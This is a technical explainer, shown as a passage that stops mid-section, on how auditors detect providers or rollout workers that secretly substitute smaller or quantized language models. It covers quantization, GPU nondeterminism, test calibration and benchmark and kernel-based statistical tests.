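# Detecting Substitution of Cheaper or Quantized Models by Inference Providers and Rollout Workers

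## The models, settings and tests involved

Model substitution is the practice of promising customers one language model and secretly serving another. A large language model is a program that writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The biggest models need more hardware than most of their users own, so those users send requests to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the text through an API (a programming interface), usually charging by the token. The customer sees the model's advertised name and the answer but not the computation, and a cheaper model can write an answer that looks much the same.

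The same gap exists in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Some projects run these attempts, called rollouts, on strangers' machines and pay for each valid batch. If the difference goes undetected, the owner of such a rollout worker earns the same for a batch that cost half as much to produce.

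*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that saves money by billing for a 405-billion-parameter model while running the 70-billion-parameter one from the same family, or a compressed copy of the large one. It also describes a more innocent case, in which an overloaded provider sends requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. In both cases the customer pays for a model that did not write the answer. A provider can also substitute on only a fraction of requests, which is called *mixing*, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that this can't be detected from any single response. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a related fraud that doesn't require substituting a model, in which the provider bills for more tokens than the model produced.

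An auditor is whoever tests the provider or worker. The test checks whether they kept to the specification, which is the promised model weights, numerical precision, prompt template and sampling settings. The reference model is a trusted copy of the model that the auditor runs to that specification.

### From prompt to token

The provider's software first places the user's message inside a prompt template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from any instructions. It may add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user never sees, and then it splits the result into tokens. In the standard outline given by Modular, a maker of AI software, the program then turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and converts the last layer's result (the final hidden state) into one raw score, or logit, for every token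 in the vocabulary. The layers contain weights, or parameters, which are numbers fixed during training. The intermediate values computed for a particular prompt are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $\ell_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the favourite is 2.7 times as likely as the other. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, treats a temperature of zero as greedy sampling, meaning that the top-scoring token always wins. The logarithm of $p_i$ is the token's log probability, which many audits use as their raw material.

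Two filters often shorten the list of candidate tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their probabilities add up to $p$. In an example from Google Cloud, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, only A and B remain, and at a temperature of 1 their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

Most modern engines make the final, random choice of token with a method called the Gumbel-max trick, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step. After filtering, the software draws a random number $z_i$ for each remaining token from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and picks the token with the largest $\ell_i + T z_i$. This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The random numbers come from a generator that yields the same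 sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The logits, settings and seed therefore determine the next token completely. The software appends that token to the text and starts again.

The forward pass accounts for nearly all the cost of this process, so a provider can save money there. It can load a smaller model or one with layers or weights pruned. It can also store the weights in fewer bits, or compress the values it keeps about earlier tokens. A rollout worker can also keep using an outdated checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) instead of downloading the new one after each update.

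The steps around the forward pass cost almost nothing, so a wrong temperature, a garbled template or the wrong seed saves no money and looks more like carelessness than fraud. The system prompt is harder to judge, because *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may alter it on purpose to steer answers toward its own commercial goals. Many honest providers also choose temperatures, cutoffs, repetition penalties and default system prompts without documenting them, which *API-TAIL* treats as the central difficulty of auditing from text.

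### Fewer bits per number

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, give the usual formula for $b$-bit integers. The step size $s$ is the largest absolute value in a group of numbers divided by $2^{b-1}-1$, and each number in the group is rounded to the nearest whole multiple of $s$.

Quantizing the four weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 to 4 bits gives a step of 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The computer stores the integers 7, −3, 1 and 0, and reads them back as 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. If a layer multiplies these weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sums the products, the original weights give 0.56 and the quantized ones 0.40. At 8 bits, the step shrinks to about 0.0055 and the sum is 0.557. Small errors like these occur in every layer and change the logits, so the quantized model assigns slightly different probabilities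 to the same tokens, and an audit for quantization looks for these differences.

One large weight can make rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If a weight of 7.0 were added to the four above, the 4-bit step would become 1.0, so 0.70 would round to 1 and the three smaller weights would round to 0. Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts* therefore describes using a separate scale for each channel or block, which takes slightly more memory but preserves much more detail.

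Floating-point formats have fine steps between values near zero and coarser steps further out. Each number has a sign bit, some exponent bits for its rough size and some fraction bits (the mantissa) for its detail. Developers commonly release weights in BF16, which has 7 fraction bits, so neighbouring values just above 1.0 are 1/128 apart. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses this spacing to work out which changes to a weight are lost in rounding. The memory column below is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and uses the formula in Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive*, which multiplies the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter.

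| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / fraction | Step just above 1.0, before scaling | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 1/1024 | 16 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 1/128 | 16 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 1/8 | 8 GB |
| INT8 | 8 | integer, 256 values | depends on the scale | 8 GB |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1/2 | 4 GB plus scales |
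| INT4 | 4 | integer, 16 values | depends on the scale | 4 GB plus scales |

FP4 has fifteen distinct values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scaling them. MXFP4 attaches an 8-bit scale to every 32 values, so each value takes 4.25 bits. NVFP4 attaches a scale to every 16 values and needs about 4.5 bits per value. At those rates, the 8-billion-parameter model takes 4.25 to 4.5 GB.

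Quantizing larger models reduces the number of graphics processors (GPUs) needed to run them. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 220 GB and need three 80 GB GPUs. At 8 bits they need two GPUs, and at 4 bits they need one.

Quantization is not dishonest in itself. Red Hat estimates that almost every language model in commercial use runs quantized, and Huang and colleagues describe models whose developers trained most of the weights in 4 bits, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Serving GPT-OSS at 4 bits therefore follows its specification, but a provider that promises a model in BF16 and serves it at 4 bits is substituting.

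### Prefill, decode and the cost of checking

A model generates text in two phases. In prefill, the software runs the whole prompt through the layers in one parallel pass. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the software stores two sets of intermediate values, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, it takes up 0.125 GB per thousand tokens, according to figures reproduced in Novita AI's *How Much RAM Memory Does Llama 3.1 70B Use?* At that rate, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 16 GB, as much as the weights. A provider that quantizes the cache can fit more conversations on the same GPU, even if it leaves the weights unchanged.

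Decode uses hardware poorly because the GPU spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. For each new token, it has to move the weights from its main memory to the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, this means moving 16 GB per token, 500 times for a 500-token answer. Providers reduce this inefficiency by generating answers for many users at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them, but the decode steps still have to run one after another.

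An auditor who already has the finished answer does not need to generate it token by token. The logits at any position depend only on the tokens before it, all of which the auditor knows. The auditor can therefore feed the prompt and answer to the reference model together and get the logits and activations for every position in a single prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode in practice. For one training network, *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) puts checking at up to 100 times as fast as generating. Much of the gap between these estimates probably comes from how efficiently the provider batches its work. The auditor can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of answers, but still needs machines that can hold the promised model. The recomputed numbers will also differ slightly from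 the provider's even when both parties are honest, because GPUs round sums differently when they add in a different order.

### Two auditors and what they can see

When a customer audits an API from outside, the provider chooses the hardware and software and may ignore the temperature the customer requests. The customer may also lack a reference model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so the auditor has to use a trusted provider or the endpoint's past behaviour as the reference.

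A trainer who audits rollout workers sets the rules they follow, as in the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with contributors' machines. Workers download the current weights, generate rollouts in BF16 with software that the trainer supplies, and submit each rollout with a compact summary of its activations. Validators, the network's auditors, recompute the activations by prefill and check them against the summary. Accepted batches go to the machines that update the model, and the worker receives a reward. Each worker also compares a checksum of its download with a published value, which shows that the file arrived intact but not that the worker used it.

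Rollout workers have a strong incentive to quantize the model, because generating rollouts takes up to 70% of the time of a training step, according to figures collected by Zhou and colleagues, and 8-bit rollouts run faster in about half the memory. Longer answers take more compute, so Jaghouar and colleagues also guard against workers that cut answers short. Substitution harms the trainer differently from a customer, because the training formula assumes that the rollouts come from the model being updated. If they come from a quantized or outdated copy, every update is biased, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this can make training collapse. Some laboratories knowingly generate rollouts in 8 or even 4 bits and correct for the mismatch mathematically. As with GPT-OSS, whether quantization counts as substitution depends on what the specification allows.

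What an auditor can test depends on what comes back from the provider:

- **Text only.** Every API offers this much. With a reference model, the auditor can still compute how probable each returned token was under the promised model.
- **Log probabilities.** Some APIs report the provider's own figures for the chosen token or for several leading candidates. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found them at seven of eleven services. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the top 20, while Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius gave none.
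- **A shared random seed.** If the auditor knows the seed and the sampling method, the reference model should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Greedy sampling has a similar effect without a seed, since it leaves nothing to chance.
- **Activations.** The final hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes per token at 16 bits. Sending all of that is wasteful, so workers send an activation fingerprint, a short summary that the auditor can recompute.

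Getting activations, and usually seeds, requires the provider's cooperation. A trainer can make supplying them a condition of payment, but a customer mostly cannot. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) criticizes many auditing methods for assuming privileged access that hosted services do not give.

### The vocabulary of testing

An audit starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues write this as $P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$, meaning that for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the API returns $y$ with the same probability as the promised model would. The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ for some prompts. If many settings count as honest, the null hypothesis covers all of them, and statisticians call it composite.

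The auditor reduces a batch of answers to one number, the test statistic, where larger values are more suspicious. One token provides little evidence, so the statistic is usually an average or count over many tokens. The auditor then computes it for batches from machines known to be honest and sets a threshold near the top of that range. If 5% of honest batches score above the threshold, the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The p-value for a single batch is the share of honest batches that would score at least as high.

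Power is the probability that the test flags a real substitution. It depends on the substitute, the number of answers and the amount of mixing. If a provider substitutes on 10% of requests, a batch of 200 answers contains only about 20 from the substitute, and the other 180 make the substitution harder to detect. Raising the threshold for flagging a provider reduces false accusations but also reduces power. A test with little power passes almost every provider, so a pass can't be interpreted without knowing the test's power.

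Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores above a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three honest batches score 1, 2 and 3, and three dishonest ones score 2.5, 4 and 5. The dishonest batch scores higher in eight of the nine possible honest-dishonest pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

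AUC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it can be high for a test that an auditor could not safely use. Suppose one honest batch in ten, perhaps from an unusual GPU, scores above every dishonest batch, and the other nine score below every dishonest batch. The AUC is 0.9, but any threshold that wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest batches must be above every dishonest score, so the test would detect no dishonest batches.

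## Writing the specification and measuring honest variation

A provider that advertises "Llama 3.1 8B" leaves open many choices that change the probabilities of the returned tokens. It could store the weights in 16 bits or 8, use an old or new prompt template, and discard unlikely tokens at any cutoff. An auditor who tests for "the same model" therefore has no definite distribution to test against. A testable specification has to fix every choice that affects the output. The following example is for an open-weight model and uses the precision and sampling settings from Karvonen and colleagues' reference runs.

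| Part | Example of a testable statement |
|---|---|
| Weights | The SHA-256 hash of every weight file |
| Precision | BF16 for the weights, the activations and the KV cache |
| Inference engine | vLLM, with its version number, and the accepted types and numbers of GPUs |
| Chat template | The exact text, including the default system prompt and any date |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 50, no repetition penalty |
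| Seed | One seed per request, turned into Gumbel noise by vLLM's sampling code |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A hash of a model's weights identifies them but does not determine the model's output. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that ten separate registrations of one model produced matching fingerprints, yet 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs on a fixed input gave different tokens.

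The specification needs separate entries for the precision of the weights, activations and cache because a provider can quantize any one of them without the others. For example, "w4a16" in the name of one 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Small differences in templates can cause large differences in output. When Karvonen and colleagues tested public Llama 3.1 8B services in November 2025, they found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence from the reference model. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date into the system prompt. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that when a set of runs lasted past midnight, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to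 produce different answers on different GPUs. An auditor who replays yesterday's answers with today's date could mistake the difference for a substitution.

The same seed can also produce different answers from identical logits, depending on the code that uses it. vLLM feeds the seed to a random number generator for each request. SGLang, another open-source engine, computes its Gumbel noise with a seeded hash function, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Hugging Face's software draws one number between 0 and 1 instead of using Gumbel noise. It then adds up the token probabilities in order and picks the token at which the total passes that number.

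### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that follow the same specification can return different text, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, for example, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Computing 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right gives 1, because 1.003 rounds down to 1 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the error in each sum much smaller, but every layer of a model computes thousands of these sums and passes its errors to the next.

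The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small GPU program that carries out an operation such as multiplying matrices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives exactly the same bits each time. The main cause of variation is therefore not the unpredictable order in which the GPU's parallel cores finish, although many engineers blame it.

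The main cause is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for its own share of the work. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, which the auditor can neither see nor control.

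Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

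The type of GPU also affects the output, because software libraries select different kernels for different chips, and the chips' matrix units round in ways that NVIDIA does not document. Cooper and colleagues ran three smaller models with greedy sampling on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems.

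These differences arise where the top two tokens are nearly tied. At a typical position, the top token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 4 to 19, depending on the model, which is too much for rounding to overturn. But at about 1% of positions the gap is less than 0.1, and Cooper and colleagues found that changing the GPU typically shifts the gap by about 0.06. Long answers contain many such positions. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, then $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of 1,000-token answers would diverge somewhere. After the first flip, the two machines are continuing different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are affected most, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

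An auditor who compares whole answers would therefore accuse nearly every provider. Feeding the provider's answer to the reference model avoids the snowballing, since both machines then score the same text, but it introduces a smaller discrepancy. The provider generated the tokens one at a time with a KV cache, while the auditor processes them together, and standard attention kernels add numbers in a different order in the two cases. Ong and colleagues found that the resulting errors in the activations grow moderately with position in the answer, so an auditor should measure honest variation on answers about as long as those in the audit.

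Splitting a model across several GPUs changes the order of addition again. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. For some layers, each GPU computes part of the same sum and the parts are then combined, so two GPUs add in a different order from four.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which performs a different calculation. Some of these models also limit how many tokens each expert can take, so which experts process a customer's tokens can depend on the other requests in the batch.

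### What batch-invariant kernels fix

A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by using one kernel configuration for all batch sizes and splitting long attention sums into pieces of a fixed size, instead of a fixed number of pieces. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang. The feature is still in beta in vLLM, but according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and has been validated on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

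Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same output on different hardware setups. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, ordinary kernels gave a different answer for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels still gave an average of 7.9 different answers per problem. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 1 by doing the additions in a fixed binary tree order, which is the same for one GPU or eight. Together, the batch-invariant kernels and the fixed order added 22% to 63% to the time needed to generate an answer.

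Agreement between different types of GPU is even harder to achieve. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid the undocumented matrix units and fix the order of every addition in the linear layers, which do most of the computation. With these kernels, the output text differed between GPUs on only one problem across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and they traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced. They have not tested the method on other manufacturers' chips. *EigenAI* (2026) instead requires every machine to use the same GPU architecture.

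If every provider adopted such measures, an auditor could rerun a request and check that the tokens matched exactly. A trainer might be able to require this of rollout workers, but a commercial provider would lose speed and probably uses several kinds of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect statistical tests to remain necessary. Such a test requires measuring how much outputs differ between machines that follow the specification.

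### Calibrating the test

Calibration measures honest variation and uses it to set the test's threshold. The procedure below follows Karvonen and colleagues, with the threshold set directly from the honest scores.

1. **Choose several setups that the specification allows.** Karvonen and colleagues used A100 and H200 GPUs, singly and in groups of four, and two inference engines.
2. **Generate answers on each setup.** They used 2,000 prompts from a public set of conversations and stopped each answer at 512 tokens.
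3. **Replay the answers through the reference model and score every token.** Their score is zero if the reference model, given the same seed, picks the same token as the provider, and otherwise grows with the size of the disagreement.
4. **Clip the most extreme scores and average the rest into batches.** Clipping stops a few wild tokens from dominating the average. The batches should be as large as those in the real audit.
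5. **Pool the batch averages and set the threshold.** For a false-positive rate of 1%, this is the 99th percentile of the pool. The auditor then checks the rate on honest batches held back from the earlier steps.

Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate requires a lot of honest data. Out of 1,000 honest batches, only ten score above the 99th percentile, and a threshold for a rate of 0.1% would depend on a single batch. The test should also flag only high scores, because a provider whose hardware matches the auditor's will agree with the reference model unusually well and get a low score.

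Pooling honest batches from different setups can hide an unfairly high false-positive rate for one of them. Suppose 90% of the batches come from common GPUs and 10% from a rare one that produces larger differences. If a threshold flags 1% of the pool, all the flagged batches may come from the rare GPU, and its owners would then face a false-positive rate of 10%. The auditor can prevent this by computing a threshold for each setup and using the highest, though that makes the test less sensitive on the other setups.

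Few auditors can collect every kind of hardware that a provider might use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method that needs only one trusted machine. The auditor makes a small change to the reference setup, such as storing the KV cache in FP8 or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and measures how far the scores move. The auditor then flags a provider only if its scores differ from the reference by more than that amount. Ong and colleagues instead use one set of fixed thresholds, based on the errors they observed, for all the models they tested at a given precision.

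### Where noise ends and deviation begins

The suggestion to use an FP8 cache amounts to treating a form of quantization as noise. Karvonen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, show why it is hard to set the boundary between the two anywhere else. The reference model ran on one H200 GPU with vLLM. The last column gives the score that only 1% of tokens exceeded.

| Setup being checked | Tokens matching the reference | 99th-percentile score |
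|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (same as the reference) | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.61 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 95% | 2.26 |
| FP8 weights | 97% | 0.41 |
| FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 |

The Hugging Face run used the promised weights at the promised precision, with extra code to make it sample tokens as vLLM does. At the 99th percentile, its score was more than four times the score for the FP8 cache and higher than the score for 4-bit weights, although Karvonen and colleagues describe its high-percentile scores as being of the same order as those for the FP8 cache. The two dense (not mixture-of-experts) models in the same study showed almost no gap between the engines. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether expert routing or some detail of the software caused the high scores.

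A statistical test can't settle whether a provider that runs Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's software is honest. Its weights are right, but its outputs differ measurably from vLLM's. Karvonen and colleagues chose to treat the difference as too large to be noise and left those runs out of their main pool. The choice of pool affected what the test could detect. When they calibrated only on the reference setup, the test detected even a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. With all the vLLM setups in the pool, the standard version of the test missed the temperature change but still detected the FP8 cache. Adding the Hugging Face runs made the FP8 cache hard to detect too, although 4-bit weights remained easy to detect.

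A wide band therefore lets a provider cheat. If the auditor accepts everything up to the effect of an FP8 cache, a provider that promised a BF16 cache can halve its cache memory and pass. It can probably also halve its weight memory by using FP8 weights, which scored no higher than the FP8 cache at the 99th percentile in any of the three models. An auditor who wants to catch 8-bit weights needs to define the band with a smaller perturbation than the FP8 cache.

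A narrow band is more likely to flag honest providers with unusual machines. The single A100 in the table ran the promised model on the promised engine, yet its 99th-percentile score was higher than the FP8 cache's. Rarer chips are less well understood. Most studies of this variation have covered only NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which made the first measurements on Huawei's. An auditor who has calibrated only on NVIDIA hardware can't tell whether a high score from a Huawei machine comes from quantization or ordinary rounding.

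A trainer can avoid much of this dilemma by naming the engine and GPU types in the specification and rejecting work done on anything else. A customer usually doesn't know what hardware the provider uses, so the band has to cover every setup the customer would accept, and some small substitutions will fall within it.

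## Comparing returned text with a reference model

Every API returns text, so a test that needs only text works on any service. The most obvious one is to give the API a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and compare its score with the promised model's. A much weaker substitute will fail, but quantization usually reduces accuracy too little for a single score to reveal it.

### Benchmark scores

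Cai and colleagues ran five open-weight models and their FP8 versions at a temperature of 0.5 on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the mean score and standard deviation across runs, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
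|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 65.4 ± 4.7 | 20.4 ± 1.9 | 22.6 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, FP8 | 62.3 ± 0.2 | 61.6 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 0.0 | 20.2 ± 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 1.6 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 29.6 ± 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, FP8 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 2.0 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 33.2 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 ± 0.1 | 86.8 ± 1.1 | 37.4 ± 1.4 | 30.1 ± 4.6 |
| Qwen2 72B, FP8 | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 37.7 ± 0.0 | 31.1 ± 2.0 |

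On GSM8K, the FP8 version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.9 points lower on average, but each version's score varied by almost 2 points from run to run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the FP8 version would beat the original in more than a third of single-run comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the FP8 versions of both large models scored higher on average than the originals. The biggest drop in the table, 5 points on MATH for Llama 3 8B, is hard to interpret because the FP8 version's score did not vary at all over four runs, which is unlikely at a temperature of 0.5 if the runs were independent.

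The MMLU scores are much steadier, and four of the five FP8 versions scored slightly lower. But Cai and colleagues averaged 100 runs simulated from the model's probabilities for each answer letter, and a customer who pays for one run can't average out the noise this way. The researchers still consider a single run reliable enough to expose a clearly weaker model at temperatures up to 1. However, a provider that keeps its temperature secret can blame a low score on a high temperature.

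### Comparing answers question by question

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives both models the same questions and compares them only on those that exactly one model gets right. This uses information that is lost when comparing total scores. Suppose only the reference model is right on $b$ questions, and only the tested model is right on $c$. If the models are equally accurate, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss, so the p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b + c$ tosses. This is a one-sided version of a test Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

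For Llama 3.1 8B with an FP8 KV cache, 25,282 questions gave $b$ = 1,241 and $c$ = 1,042, a drop in accuracy of 0.79 percentage points (p ≈ 0.00002). For Llama 3.3 70B with the same cache format, 20,282 questions gave $b$ = 453 and $c$ = 395, a drop of 0.29 points (p = 0.025). Kübler and colleagues rely on this second result when they claim that their method can attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation.

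The evidence for that claim is weaker than it sounds. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways and call a drop significant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. For the 70B model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using the smallest of three p-values raises the false-positive rate to as much as 15%. The method flagged none of the honest setups they tried. Rerunning the 8B model, or changing its engine, GPU type or number of GPUs, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of answers between right and wrong, with about as many changing in each direction.

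The auditor needs no log probabilities for this test, only the API's answers and the reference model's result on each of the same questions. A published overall score is not enough. The number of questions follows from the power formula that Kübler and colleagues give. For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, it is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2 f}{\delta^2},$$

where $f$ is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and $\delta$ is the drop in accuracy. With the 70B model's $f$ of 4.2%, detecting a drop of 0.3 points takes about 29,000 questions. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, it would take about twelve times as many.

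An auditor can save money by dropping questions that the reference model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these are less likely to distinguish it from a substitute. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time. Removing them nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the disagreements with a 4-bit version of the model.

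Even with enough questions, the test detects only a loss of accuracy. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 changed the result on 8.7% of questions, but 1,095 answers got worse and 1,106 got better, so accuracy did not fall and the test could not detect the change. A customer who cares only about accuracy may not mind, but a provider that promised 16-bit weights has still broken the specification. A provider can also recognize the questions of a public benchmark and treat them specially.

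### Model Equality Testing

To detect any change in the model, not only a loss of accuracy, the auditor has to compare the text itself. Simple comparisons don't work. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs with greedy decoding, none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to tell original from quantized text, but the classifiers were right only 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family and developer.

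Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a collection of answers from the API with a collection from the reference model. In their main experiments, the auditor uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia passage, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The auditor samples at temperature 1 and cuts each answer off at 50 tokens. The test then checks whether the API's answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble one another.

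Measuring resemblance requires a kernel, which here means a function that scores the similarity of two strings (and has nothing to do with the GPU kernels described earlier). Gao and colleagues use one based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which they agree:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the auditor pads shorter strings to reach it. The positions can hold tokens or characters. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this kernel. If $y$ and $y'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two API answers to the same prompt, then

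$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)].$$

If both sources run the same model, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from sampling noise. If they run different models, answers from the same source are usually more similar than answers from different sources, and the MMD is positive.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word. The reference model returns "cat", "cat" and "car", and the API returns "cot", "cot" and "cod". Among the reference answers, the two copies of "cat" agree in three positions and each agrees with "car" in two, so the average per pair is 7/3. The API's answers also average 7/3. The nine pairs with one word from each source agree in 13 positions in total, an average of 13/9. The MMD is therefore 7/3 + 7/3 − 26/9, or about 1.78.

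To test whether 1.78 is unusually large, the auditor pools the six words, splits them at random into two groups of three, and recomputes the MMD. If the sources are the same, the real split is just another random split. The p-value is the share of possible splits with an MMD at least as high as the real one. Of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped reach 1.78, and no other exceeds 0.11, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. This is the lowest p-value that three answers from each source can give, however different the models are. With four from each, there are 70 possible splits and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

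The pooled texts in a real audit can be split into two collections in too many ways to list, so the auditor samples several hundred or a thousand of these splits. Gao and colleagues mostly used an alternative that takes more computation. They repeatedly drew both collections from the reference model to measure how much the MMD varies by chance. The two methods had similar power.

### What the kernel test detects

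Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The results behind that median vary widely. The table gives the power for six of their models, with 250 answers from each source. The reference model ran at 32-bit precision. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in text so that it can recognize the text later.

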